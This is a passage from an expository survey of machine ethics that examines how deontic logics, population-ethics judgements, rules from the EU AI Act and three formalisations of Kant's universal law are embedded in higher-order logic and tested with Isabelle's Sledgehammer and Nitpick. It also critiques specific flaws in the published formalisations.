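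The alternative is a deep embedding, which represents formulas as data and defines truth by recursion over their structure. This makes it possible to prove statements about all formulas by induction inside the prover, but Benzmüller and colleagues avoid deep embeddings because such inductions hinder automation. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) covers both kinds of embedding.

A shallow embedding needs a separate argument that it reproduces the intended logic. Logicians call an embedding "faithful" if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues make faithfulness a key test for every logic in their collection, which includes SDL, Åqvist's system E, and José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic logic. Faithfulness concerns only the relation between the two logics, so an embedding can be faithful even if the rules written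 in it misstate the law or the moral principle.

The method also requires truth conditions that can be written out. Benzmüller and colleagues report only first experiments with input/output logic, where a norm is a rule that produces duties from facts and has no truth value.

### Decidability and complexity

The languages differ greatly in how hard their reasoning problems are. The guarded fragment in the table is the part of first-order logic in which every quantifier is restricted by an atomic formula. "For all y, if R(x, y), then …" is allowed as long as the part after "then" has no free variables other than x and y. The translation of O always has this form.

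| Question | Does some procedure always answer? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is a formula of propositional SDL valid? | yes | memory polynomial in the formula's length; exponential time for all known procedures |
| Is such a formula true at a world of a given finite model? | yes | time roughly proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula |
| Is a guarded formula valid? | yes | doubly exponential time, or exponential if the number of variables is limited |
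| Is a first-order formula valid? | only when the answer is yes | no computable limit |
| Is a formula of SDL with quantifiers over individuals valid? | only when the answer is yes | no computable limit |
| Is a HOL formula valid in all Henkin models? | only when the answer is yes | no computable limit |
| Is a HOL formula valid in all standard models? | no, not even when the answer is yes | no computable limit |

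The last two rows differ in what "all properties" means. In a standard model, a quantifier over properties covers every set of individuals. In a Henkin model it may cover fewer sets, as long as they include every set definable in the language. A proof that is sound for Henkin models is also sound for standard ones.

Model checking, in the second row, is cheap because somebody has already supplied the model. A validity question concerns all models at once.

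### The defence of HOL

Benzmüller and colleagues report that using HOL often meets with scepticism, especially from people in knowledge representation, a field built on specialised and efficient formalisms. They reply that HOL has decidable fragments and that the embedding maps decidable problems into them. Their example is the formula □(φ ∧ ψ). When a user asks whether it is valid, the prover unfolds it to

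∀w ∀v (¬R(w, v) ∨ (φ(v) ∧ ψ(v)))

which is a guarded formula. The second half of the reply is about tools. Isabelle/HOL has a component called Sledgehammer that passes a problem to many external programs. Some are first-order provers. Others are SAT solvers, which decide whether a propositional formula can be true, or SMT solvers, which extend this to arithmetic and other theories. A problem in a simple fragment therefore reaches a program built for that fragment.

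Translating a propositional problem into higher-order logic does not make it undecidable, since it is still the same problem. But Sledgehammer is not guaranteed to run the procedure that would settle it. It runs a collection of provers for a limited time, and they may all time out.

In principle, a model finder could prove that an SDL formula cannot be true. If a formula with n subformulas can be true at all, it can be true in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so it would be enough to search every model up to that size and find none in which the formula is true. For 20 subformulas, the limit is over a million worlds, while the models in the studies below have fewer than ten.

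The reply also does not address specifications with quantifiers, which include nearly all the interesting ones. The data-protection rules, for example, covered every data item, and the AI Act's rules cover every AI system. Such problems were undecidable before translation, so HOL adds no new difficulty, but the decidable fragments do not help either unless the author can replace "every patient" with a finite list.

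Finally, some conditions on the relation between worlds are not guarded. Transitivity, for example, links three worlds, and no single atomic formula mentions all of them. Modal logics with transitive relations can be decidable, but only by methods designed for them, and a general-purpose prover does not detect when those methods apply.

### System E and the meaning of "best"

*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) uses an embedding of system E to study the logic itself. In system E, O(A/B) is true if A holds at the best B-worlds. If some worlds are incomparable, "best" can have several meanings, and each meaning requires only a different definition in the file.

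| Rule | O(A/B) is true if |
|---|---|
| Optimality | A holds at every B-world that is at least as good as all B-worlds |
| Maximality | A holds at every B-world that no other B-world beats |
| David Lewis's rule | there are no B-worlds, or there is a world with A and B such that every B-world at least as good as it is an A-world |

Lewis's rule does not assume that there are best worlds. Without that assumption, the maximality rule has a serious flaw. If B is possible but there is no best B-world, every duty given B holds vacuously, including conflicting ones, as Isabelle confirmed. Under Lewis's rule, Nitpick found a two-world model in which two duties conflict and a third does not follow.

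Parent and Benzmüller then tested how properties of the betterness ranking correspond to further axioms. Logicians had established these correspondences by hand.

| Axiom, in English | Property under maximality | Under optimality |
|---|---|---|
| In a possible situation, whatever is obligatory is permitted | there is a best world for every possible condition | same |
| Fulfilling one duty leaves the others in force | every world that meets a condition is either best or worse than a best one | same |
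| A duty given "B or C" is a duty given B or a duty given C | interval order | same |
| Doing something permitted leaves the duties in force | transitivity and totality | transitivity |

Totality means that any two worlds are comparable. An interval order is a ranking that allows for differences too small to notice, so a and b can be equally good, and b and c equally good, even though a and c are not.

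In every row, Sledgehammer proved that the property is sufficient for the axiom, and Nitpick found countermodels to the axiom when the property was missing. The reverse direction, from axiom to property, failed each time. Parent and Benzmüller attribute this to working with individual models, in which the letters have fixed meanings. In their code for the first row, for example, φ and ψ are two particular propositions, so the test assumed only that the axiom held for that pair.

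HOL can also quantify over φ and ψ, which makes the reverse direction easy to prove by hand for the first row. If some possible φ had no best worlds, O(ψ/φ) and O(¬ψ/φ) would both hold vacuously, so the axiom would fail for φ. They left this stronger form of the question for future research.

The tools ran fast on a laptop-class processor. Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds, and Sledgehammer proved 34 formulas and six relations between properties in 95 seconds. The proofs are less readable than Bringsjord's group would want. Sledgehammer lists the definitions and assumptions it used but does not give the derivation, and attempts to get readable proofs mostly failed. Nitpick displays the whole model, so a person can check it.

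### The mere addition paradox

Their second experiment concerns population ethics. Derek Parfit argued that some plausible principles lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion. For any large population with very good lives, there would be a better one that is much larger but whose members have lives barely worth living. The argument repeats a smaller one, the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. In A, everybody has a very good life. A+ adds to A some people whose lives are worth living but less good. B is as large as A+, everyone in it is equally well off, and its average welfare is slightly above that of A+ but below that of A. Three judgements seem plausible:

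- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living makes nothing worse.
- B is better than A+.

If "at least as good" is transitive, the last two imply that B is at least as good as A, which contradicts the first. Larry Temkin and others therefore reject transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller asked whether a weaker condition would be enough.

They defined "φ is at least as good as ψ" as "φ is permitted, given φ or ψ". This standard definition derives a ranking of propositions from the ranking of worlds. They then imposed different conditions on the ranking of worlds. Quasi-transitivity requires only that strict betterness be transitive. Acyclicity is weaker and forbids only cycles of strict betterness.

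| Condition on worlds | Optimality | Maximality | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| transitivity and totality | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| transitivity | inconsistent | inconsistent in finite models | inconsistent |
| interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| quasi-transitivity | consistent | inconsistent in finite models | consistent |
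| acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |

One world per population is enough to illustrate acyclicity. Let A be better than B, B better than A+, and A and A+ equally good. Strict betterness then has no cycle, and all three judgements are true.

Quasi-transitivity is a more doubtful solution. If each population had only one world, quasi-transitivity would make A better than A+, because A is better than B and B is better than A+. That contradicts the second judgement under all three rules. The consistent models must therefore contain several worlds with the same population that do not all have the same place in the ranking. But Parfit's conclusion compares populations with other things equal, so a model that depends on other differences between worlds seems not to address it.

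Under maximality, Sledgehammer proved the inconsistency for transitive rankings of up to seven worlds but timed out beyond that. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that any model of the three judgements with a transitive or quasi-transitive ranking needs an endless series of better and better B-worlds. One such model has two groups of worlds, with no world in one group comparable to any in the other. In the first group, one A-world ranks above one B-world. In the second, one A+-world ranks below an endless ascending series of B-worlds. The ranking is transitive and the three judgements hold, but Nitpick can never find this model because it is infinite.

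They call this last solution questionable because endless series make the maximality rule generate conflicting duties. They recommend weakening transitivity instead, and say that quasi-transitivity and acyclicity work whichever rule one chooses, but their own results show that quasi-transitivity fails under maximality in finite models. They also claim that automation removes the need for logical expertise. Automation let them try many variations quickly, but they had to prove the result about endless series by hand.

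### The EU AI Act in several logics

The second case is a statute, the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It classifies AI systems by risk and imposes duties on those who make, import and use them. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) listed the kinds of statement the Act contains and tried to formalise some of them in LogiKEy.

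| What the Act contains | Example | Logic proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| duties and prohibitions | banned practices in Article 5 | SDL | provers succeeded |
| duties after a breach | correcting a non-compliant system | Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic | provers succeeded |
| duties of particular agents | providers must have a quality management system | temporal deontic stit logic, or dyadic logic with agents | partial |
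| exceptions | police use of biometric identification | non-monotonic logic | written out by hand in SDL |
| beliefs | a provider "has reason to consider" a system non-compliant | epistemic logic | not tried |
| time on its own | checks before a system goes on the market | tense logic | not tried |
| vagueness | "strictly necessary" | fuzzy logic | not tried |

One rule for Article 5 is that an AI system ought to be prohibited if it uses subliminal techniques, results in harm and has the purpose of distorting behaviour. In experiments for her master's thesis, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), Lawniczak described a system with all three features, and Sledgehammer proved that it ought to be prohibited. When she left out the purpose, Nitpick found a countermodel, as it should have. All the rules are true in that countermodel, so they are consistent.

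The proofs do not show that the rules match the Act. The thesis cites a 2021 text, and the final version is broader. The social scoring formula applies only to systems that public authorities use, a limit the final text does not contain, so it does not cover a private company's scoring system. The manipulation formula omits deceptive techniques, as well as systems that distort behaviour without that purpose. No rule connects "prohibited" with anyone's conduct, so a company that sells a prohibited system breaks no duty in the formalisation.

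The formulas also mishandle the exception in Article 5, which bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three objectives. Lawniczak wrote two rules for this. Under the first, a system that pursues one of the objectives without being strictly necessary for it ought to be prohibited. Under the second, there is no obligation to prohibit a system that is strictly necessary for its objective. The tests gave the right answers for a system with one objective. But a system with none of the three triggers neither rule, although the Act bans it. A system that is necessary for one objective and unnecessary for another triggers both rules, which makes the premises contradictory, because the formulas classify the system as a whole while the Act permits or forbids each use.

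Lawniczak formalised a case in which one duty applies after another is breached. The provider ought to make high-risk systems comply, and ought to inform the authorities if a system does not. She added that the provider ought not to inform them if the system complies, and assumed a system that does not comply. Her thesis includes an SDL version, from which Sledgehammer proves a contradiction. In Carmo and Jones's logic, Nitpick found a model and Sledgehammer proved that the provider ought to inform the authorities.

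In the code of *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018), several duties combine into one only if some world in the situation under consideration fulfils them all, which is one reason the contradiction does not arise. SDL has no such restriction, so it derives an impossible duty. But the contradiction in SDL also depends on the premise Lawniczak added to match Chisholm's pattern. In a note to their paper, Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". With "need not", SDL is consistent on this example too, though its ideal worlds would then contain a compliant system and a report that it does not comply.

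Duties of particular agents caused the most trouble. Lawniczak embedded the temporal deontic stit logic of 2019. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms. Nitpick refuted none of them, but it also found no model, presumably because all the models are infinite. Time that never ends and never returns to an earlier moment must contain infinitely many moments. A user of this logic can therefore prove that a rule follows from the Act, but can't use Nitpick to check that the premises are consistent or that an unwanted conclusion does not follow.

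She also extended the dyadic logic in two ways. The first version gives each type of agent its own obligation operator. It handled duties that arise after a breach, and Nitpick found models with up to two worlds, but it could not refer to a subset of providers. The second version uses a single operator that takes the agent as an argument, so it can refer to such subsets. However, Nitpick found models with only one world, and duties after a breach caused difficulties. These difficulties are unsurprising because Carmo and Jones's axioms rule out impossible duties, so every duty in a one-world model is fulfilled and there is no breach to reason about.

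### The choice after translation

Both studies use one prover for several logics, so the need for software no longer dictates an author's choice of language. The author must still decide how much of HOL to use. Keeping to the operators gives short formulas and, without quantifiers, decidable questions, but the author cannot state what van Benthem's theorem excludes. Also writing about worlds directly lets the author state anything that HOL can express, but the prover is then no longer guaranteed to reach an answer. The population study does both in one file, with the three judgements written using operators and the conditions on betterness written as ordinary classical formulas.

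An embedded deontic logic needs further axioms to become a fully axiomatised moral theory. The definition of O reduces "ought" to the relation R, and system E reduces it to a ranking, but neither explains why one world is better than another. Axioms about welfare, consent, promises or whatever else the author thinks matters have to supply that explanation. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) extends Carmo and Jones's logic with higher-order quantifiers for this purpose. Embedded logics have also been used to formalise Alan Gewirth's moral theory and Kant's universal law.

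A modal logic normally fixes the rules for "ought", while in a classical theory the author has to state them. In an embedding, the modal rules become definitions and axioms that anyone can read and replace. They are perhaps too easy to replace, because the specification looks the same afterwards. The three judgements about populations can be consistent under one definition of "best" and contradictory under another, even though their English wording is the same. An author who switches logics therefore has to rerun every test.

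## Kant's universal law in three formal languages

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law is a procedure for judging maxims, the principles people act on, rather than a list of forbidden acts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998) gives the best-known version, which permits people to act only on maxims that they can also will as laws for everyone. Kant claimed that all duties follow from this one principle. If he was right, a specification needs only one moral axiom, and the rest can be ordinary facts.

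Three works have tried to formalise Kant's formula of universal law, each in a different language. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) uses a quantified modal logic. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds the formula as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, embedded in Isabelle/HOL. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) introduces a new modal logic, FULL, whose variables range over separate sorts of thing, such as agents and actions.

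One example fits all three languages. Karli wants money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, though she does not intend to.

### What the contradiction is

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone acts on Karli's maxim. On the logical reading, the act becomes impossible, because the practice of promising would disappear. This reading works for acts that depend on a convention, but it doesn't rule out killing, which stays possible however many people do it. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. The teleological reading adds purposes that every rational being is supposed to have, such as happiness, and condemns maxims that conflict with them. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone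 acted on it. Karli would get no money, because Jan wouldn't believe her. The mother couldn't count on getting sleep, because her own mother might have killed her as an infant.

Singh and Olson adopt the practical reading, and Hooker and Kim use much the same test, though they don't call it that. Olson warns against confusing it with the Golden Rule, because it doesn't matter whether Karli would like other people to make false promises.

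### Earlier attempts

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation in 1976, using possible worlds. In Singh's presentation, its central principle is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This stops people from making exceptions of themselves, but it doesn't prohibit any particular act on its own, since it also holds if everyone may make false promises. Olson regards Kroy's version as a Golden Rule.

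In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Tom Powers proposed a simple consistency test on maxims, perhaps supported by subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. He suggested deontic logic, non-monotonic logic and belief revision (the study of what to give up when new information contradicts old beliefs) as routes to a formal version, but didn't work out any of them. Dyoub and colleagues mention a version of Kant's principle in answer set programming. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), by Bentzen and Lindner, formalised Kant's principle about treating people as ends. They called the universal law an open problem, and said their goal was to contribute to machine ethics, not to interpret Kant correctly.

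### One maxim in three versions

| | Hooker and Kim | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maxim consists of | reasons and an act | circumstances, an act and a goal | an act and a purpose |
| Universal version | everyone with the same reasons does the act | everyone does the act whenever the circumstances hold | everyone who wills the purpose does the act |
| The maxim fails if | the agent can't rationally believe that her reasons and act would still be possible | the goal is never achieved | willing the maxim and its universal version leads to a contradiction |
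| Facts needed for the false promise | false promises would stop bringing in money | nobody believes a promise that everyone makes falsely, and money depends on belief | the same two kinds of fact, and somebody else who wants travel money |
| Proofs | informal | Isabelle/HOL | by hand |

### Reasons that stop applying

Hooker and Kim call a maxim an action plan and write it C ⇒ A, meaning that the agent takes the conditions C as sufficient reason for the act A. They work through stealing a watch and lying for convenience, and the same rule covers Karli. Let N(x) mean that x needs money, G(x) that x can get it with a false promise, and F(x) that x makes a false promise. Karli, k, may act on the plan N(k) ∧ G(k) ⇒ F(k) only if:

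◇P(N(k) ∧ G(k) ∧ F(k) ∧ ∀x (N(x) ∧ G(x) ⇒ F(x)))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "Karli can believe, without being irrational, that". She would be irrational to believe this, because lenders would stop trusting people like her, and G(k) would then be false.

G introduces the practical reading. If Karli's plan were only "I need money, so I will make a false promise", it would pass, because people could still make promises that nobody believes. Hooker and Kim prevent this by requiring an agent's conditions to include every reason she needs for the act.

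Their formula is weaker than their English wording, though. It is physically possible that Karli is the only person who is short of money. Everyone else could then have the same plan and never act on it, and Jan would have no reason to be suspicious. The formula rules out the false promise only if P means "possible in circumstances like the actual ones". Hooker and Kim assume something like this in the watch case, where they point out that many customers would like a watch and could steal one.

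They also give no axioms for P or ◇, so a prover can't derive the verdict from smaller facts about trust and lending. Somebody has to supply the premise that Karli can't rationally believe the formula, and that premise only restates the verdict. They accept that the programmer still has to apply the principle, and they treat the programmer, rather than the machine, as the agent being judged. A plan must also pass two further tests. It must not interfere with other people's plans, and it must produce at least as much utility as any alternative that passes both the universal law test and the non-interference test. The utility test quantifies over actions, so it needs second-order logic.

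### An axiom in Isabelle

In Singh's system, a maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do A to achieve goal G. For Karli, C is "Karli is short of money", A is "makes a false promise to repay", and G is "Karli gets money". The verdict depends on three definitions and an axiom:

- Person s wills the maxim at a world if C → A(s) is true there.
- The maxim is effective for s at a world if G is true there exactly when s wills the maxim there.
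- The maxim is not universalisable for s if it is ineffective for s at every world where everyone wills it.
- Axiom: if a maxim is well formed and not universalisable for s, it is prohibited for s.

Whenever everyone wills the maxim, s does too, so the third definition reduces to the goal failing wherever everyone wills the maxim. The author also has to assume that C holds at every world under consideration. At a world where Karli is not short of money, C is false, so everyone automatically wills the maxim, and she may well have money there.

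The formalisation takes about 100 lines on top of the embedded logic. Nitpick found a countermodel to the formula in the logic alone, which shows that the formula does not follow from the logic. After Singh added it as an axiom, Nitpick found a model with one world and two people, which shows that the system is consistent.

Singh found that the axiom becomes inconsistent if it also covers badly formed maxims, whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". The paper doesn't give the derivation, but one way to derive a contradiction starts with a maxim whose circumstances contain the act. Everyone wills such a maxim at every world. If its goal is also impossible, the axiom prohibits it. This creates a duty not to will something that nobody can avoid willing, and Carmo and Jones's logic rules out impossible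 duties. Singh concludes from the inconsistency that a principle of the form "do X when doing X" can't guide anybody.

Singh then used Isabelle to prove verdicts in three disputed cases:

| Case | Main assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | the goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood; if everyone utters a falsehood, nobody believes it | prohibited |
| Joking | the goal requires nobody to believe the falsehood; the same assumption about trust | permissible |
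| Lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is | people don't believe what they take to be a lie; if everyone acts on a maxim, people expect others to act on it | permissible |

The third verdict follows an argument of Korsgaard's. A murderer at the door has to hide his intentions to expect an honest answer, so the person who lies to him is lying to a liar. If he announces his plan, the argument no longer applies, and Korsgaard thinks one should refuse to answer.

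### What the Isabelle proofs use

Isabelle records which premises each step of a proof cites, and Singh rightly counts this as an advantage over systems that can't explain their judgements. Here the record shows a fault that Singh doesn't discuss. The printed proof that lying is prohibited cites the axiom, the form of the maxim, its well-formedness, and the assumption that the circumstances hold, but not the premise that the maxim is a lie or the premise about trust. The same steps would therefore prohibit any well-formed maxim.

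The cause is the definition of "well formed". The English version is that the circumstances don't contain the act or the goal. The formula is:

∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))) at w

A conditional is false only if its antecedent is true and its consequent false. At every world, then, C is true, G is false, and s does not do A. The rest follows in four steps:

1. s wills the maxim at no world, because C → A(s) is false everywhere.
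2. There is no world where everyone wills the maxim (from 1).
3. The maxim is ineffective at every world where everyone wills it, because there are no such worlds (from 2).
4. The maxim is not universalisable, so the axiom prohibits it (from 3).

The axiom therefore prohibits every maxim it applies to, but it applies only to maxims that the agent doesn't act on at any world. If Karli makes her false promise at even one world, the axiom doesn't cover it. Nitpick's countermodel is consistent with this, since it has one person and one world, where the circumstances hold but neither the act nor the goal does.

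The joke is also a well-formed maxim, so the axiom prohibits it, although another proof shows that it is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the premises of that proof contradict the axiom. The murderer proof cites only the premises that the murderer's own maxim is well formed and that he is at the door. Singh notes that the proof doesn't use the common-sense assumptions and explains that they are too weak to produce a prohibition. But weak premises can't prove a permission either, so they would leave the question open.

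The likely repair is to move the quantifier, so that a maxim is well formed if C fails to imply G in at least one world and fails to imply A(s) in at least one world. The argument would then need the premises about lying and trust. Someone would have to rerun Nitpick and all the proofs, because the existing results concern a different axiom.

A second problem would remain, because only the act in Singh's types takes a person as an argument. The circumstances and the goal therefore still refer to Karli when everyone adopts her maxim. Suppose her maxim is to stay at home when she is ill, in order to recover. The universal version is that everyone, including her doctors, stays at home when Karli is ill. If she needs treatment, she won't recover, so the axiom wrongly prohibits the maxim. In Kant's version, people would stay at home only when they themselves were ill.

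Expert readers can easily miss faults like these. According to KI 2022's *Best Paper Award* page, the paper won the prize at that year's German conference on AI.

### The false promise in FULL

Olson wanted to derive effectiveness from causes and rational willing instead of defining it directly. A maxim has the form For(φ, ψ), "φ for the purpose ψ". Writing fp(k, j) for "Karli makes Jan a false promise" and money(k) for "Karli has travel money", her maxim M is:

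For(fp(k, j), money(k))

To universalise a maxim, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent and everyone named in the purpose get "for all", and anyone else named in the act gets "there is". The universal law of M, UL(M), is:

∀x (Wills(x, money(x)) → ∃y fp(x, y))

In English, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The logic adds these rules to those of first-order logic:

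| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(φ, ψ) | φ → ψ |
| R2 | Wills(a, φ) | ¬Wills(a, ¬φ) |
| R3 | φ → ψ | Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ) |
| R4′ | no premises | Wills(a, φ) → Alive(a) |
| R5 | For(φ, ψ) | φ, and the agent wills ψ |
| R6 | For(φ, ψ) | Causes(φ, ψ) |

A maxim is permissible in a world described by the facts Γ if no contradiction follows from Γ, Wills(k, UL(M)) and Wills(k, M). For the false promise, Γ contains three facts:

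- B1: somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: a promise causes someone to get travel money only if the other person believes it.
- B3: people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Olson's proof, slightly condensed, runs as follows. Here "link" stands for Causes(fp(k, j), money(k)).

1. Wills(k, UL(M)) (supposition)
2. Wills(k, somebody makes a false promise) (from 1, B1 and R3)
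3. Wills(k, nobody believes promises) (from 2, B3 and R3)
4. Wills(k, ¬link) (from 3, B2 and R3)
5. ¬Wills(k, link) (from 4 and R2)
6. Wills(k, M) (supposition)
7. Wills(k, link) (from 6, R6 and R3), which contradicts line 5

Karli wills that her false promise gets her money and also that it doesn't, so her maxim is impermissible.

### Murder and refusing to help

In Olson's second case, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The universal law is that anyone who wills to get a secure job over somebody else murders that person. The facts are that another agent wills to be hired over Karli, and that murder brings a secure job only if nobody murders you. In the universalised world, somebody murders Karli, so murdering Jan is no longer a means to her purpose. The logical reading cannot easily condemn this maxim, since murder would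 still be possible.

The verdict depends heavily on the assumption that Karli has a rival. If Jan was nominated against her wishes and nobody else wants the job, the proof fails and the murder passes the universal law test. Olson calls the assumption strong but defends it because Karli can never be certain she has no rivals. However, her uncertainty doesn't justify the premise that a rival exists.

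The third maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wills leisure, and no rational agent can live without another's help. If everyone followed the maxim, nobody would help Karli, so she wills a world where she is not alive. Since willing anything requires being alive, she also wills that she is alive. Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody at some point.

A maxim is obligatory if the opposite act *for the same purpose* is impermissible, so the formula oddly makes it Karli's duty to help somebody in order to have leisure time. A Kantian would hardly want Karli to have that purpose, yet Olson presents judging people's purposes as FULL's main advantage over logics that judge only acts.

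Olson also uses the proofs to sort duties into strict and loose ones. In the cases of promising and murder, the agent both wills and rejects the link between act and purpose, which gives a strict duty never to do the act. In the case of helping, she both wills and rejects something that all willing requires, which gives a looser duty to help sometimes. Olson's definitions classify a duty by which kind of contradiction can be derived. But in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if one kind can be derived, so can the other, and every duty counts as both strict and loose. Separating them would require examining the particular proof.

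### Willing what is not yet true

This last problem, and the ones that follow here, are not in Olson's paper. The most serious concerns R3. Olson describes it as a common rule of modal logic, but the usual version applies only when φ → ψ is a theorem. The false-promise proof applies it to conditionals that depend on B1, B2 and B3, which are contingent facts about people and promises. If that is allowed, nobody can consistently will anything that is not yet true. Suppose Karli has no travel money and wills to have some:

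1. ¬money(k) (fact)
2. Wills(k, money(k)) (fact)
3. money(k) → ¬money(k) (from 1, since a conditional with a true consequent is true)
4. Wills(k, money(k)) → Wills(k, ¬money(k)) (from 3 and R3)
5. Wills(k, ¬money(k)) (from 2 and 4)
6. ¬Wills(k, ¬money(k)) (from 2 and R2), which contradicts line 5

Karli makes the promise because she lacks the money, but Olson's background facts don't mention this. The same steps also rule out harmless maxims. If Γ shows that someone has the purpose but doesn't do the act, the universal law is false, and willing it leads to a contradiction. Any maxim that not everyone already follows is then impermissible.

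The remedy is to restrict R3 to theorems, as SDL restricts necessitation. Line 3 is not a theorem, so line 4 no longer follows. Unfortunately, lines 2 to 4 of Olson's proof no longer follow either. One way to restore the verdict is to put the facts inside what Karli wills:

Wills(k, UL(M) ∧ M ∧ B1 ∧ B2 ∧ B3)

The conjunction contradicts itself even without Γ, so the restricted rule is enough to derive a contradiction. But somebody has to decide which facts to include. "Karli has no travel money" must be left out, because M implies that she makes the promise and that the promise causes her to have money. (FULL doesn't represent times, so it can't place the lack of money before the promise and the money after it.) Facts about how people respond to broken promises must be included. Deciding which facts to keep when supposing something contrary to fact is a problem of belief revision, the third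 of Powers's routes. The same question arises for Hooker and Kim's P.

A smaller repair is also needed, because B3 is so strong that Olson's proof doesn't need the universal law. By R5, M implies that Karli makes a false promise. By B3, one false promise is enough to stop everyone believing promises, and by B2 Karli's promise then gets her nothing, so her maxim defeats itself even if nobody else adopts it. Worse, if anybody in Γ has ever made a false promise, borrowing money on an honest promise is impermissible too. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most were false, the proof would need the universal law, but B1 would have to be stronger, since one other person who wants to travel would not be enough.

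### Permission as the absence of a contradiction

Olson's rule makes a maxim permissible if no contradiction follows. This raises the same difficulty with undetected prohibitions as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first clause. FULL includes first-order logic, so no program can confirm in every case that there is no contradiction. A proof that an act is impermissible is reliable, but a search that runs out of time gives very little information about whether the act is permissible.

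Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. Applying this default when a proof search times out is cautious, but it could leave a machine with no permissible option, since the search might time out both for helping a patient and for not helping. A model finder could confirm many permissions, but FULL has rules of proof and no semantics yet, so its models are undefined. Olson plans to explore a semantic account.

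Missing facts cause the opposite error. If nobody enters the facts about rivals and secure jobs, no contradiction arises and murder is permissible. Hooker and Kim's test is lenient in the same way, because an agent may believe anything that is not irrational to believe. Singh's system, with its definition repaired, would normally leave a case undecided when facts are missing, which is safer for a machine that refers undecided cases to people.

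Olson's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and nobody has yet reported running FULL in a prover. An attempt would probably expose the problem with R3 quickly.

### Expected judgements as tests

Singh tests whether a formal version of Kant's formula is faithful by checking what follows from it, because the two can't be compared symbol by symbol. Singh lists eight properties that a Kantian system should have, and uses Isabelle to prove or refute each one for three systems: the deontic logic with no Kantian axiom, Kroy's version, and Singh's own.

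| Expected property | Logic alone | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the logic | no | yes | yes |
| Duties are the same for everyone | no | yes | yes |
| Duties never conflict | no | no | yes |
| A duty to do A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | no | no | yes |
| Acts that not everyone can do are prohibited | no | no | yes |
| The system judges maxims, not bare acts | no | no | yes |
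| It can prohibit acts that depend on conventions | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts such as killing | no | no | yes |

This is a good method, and Singh's is the only one of the three formalisations with a systematic set of tests. But Singh checked the system against the tests while writing it, so passing them all is weaker evidence than passing an independent set would be. The tests are also one-sided. Three of them require prohibitions, and a system that prohibits everything would pass all three. None requires an innocent maxim, such as sharing bread with a hungry friend so that she can eat, to be permissible. The proof about joking might have served as such a test, but its premises conflict with the axiom.

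Two simple extra checks would have caught the fault. The first is to pair every forbidden maxim with a harmless one of the same form. The second is to delete the premise that is supposed to explain a verdict and run the proof again. If the system still prohibits lying without the premise about trust, it has reached the expected verdict for the wrong reason.

Olson has an innocent case, a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life, but asserts the verdict without proving it. Because the purpose names the patient, Olson's definition gives this universal law:

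∀x ∀y (Wills(x, saved(y)) → Does(x, cut(y)))

If the surgeon's maxim were a universal law, everyone who wills that a patient's life be saved would cut into the patient, including her relatives. If we add that an operation saves a patient only when no untrained person joins in, and that her untrained brother wants her to live, the maxim is impermissible. An author could avoid this result by renaming the purpose or the act, but would then be adjusting the input to get the expected answer.

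A failed test can also show that the expectation was wrong. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who refuses medication that would make him slightly more comfortable. Michael and Susan Anderson had built a system that learned from ethicists' judgements in such cases, and its answer was that a supervisor should not be notified. In the Andersons' scoring, notifying gains one point for benefit and loses two for autonomy. Hooker and Kim reject the ethicists' judgement because they define violating someone's autonomy as interfering with an action plan, and telling a supervisor doesn't prevent the patient from doing anything he plans to do. If he would lose privileges as a result, they still consider notifying acceptable, provided he gave informed consent to this when he entered the institution.

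They distrust moral intuition because irrelevant details sway it and experts' intuitions seem no better than other people's. This leaves them with fewer ways to find mistakes in their own formulas. Anyone who tests a formalisation against expected judgements has to rely on some intuitions, and it seems sensible to use the ones almost nobody disputes, such as those about the hungry friend and the surgeon.

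### How the act is described

All three systems test a maxim that somebody has already written down, and the same act can fit many maxims. In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. This narrow plan passes because few drivers are ever in exactly that situation, so the city would not crack down if all of them did the same. The broader plan "use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time" fails.

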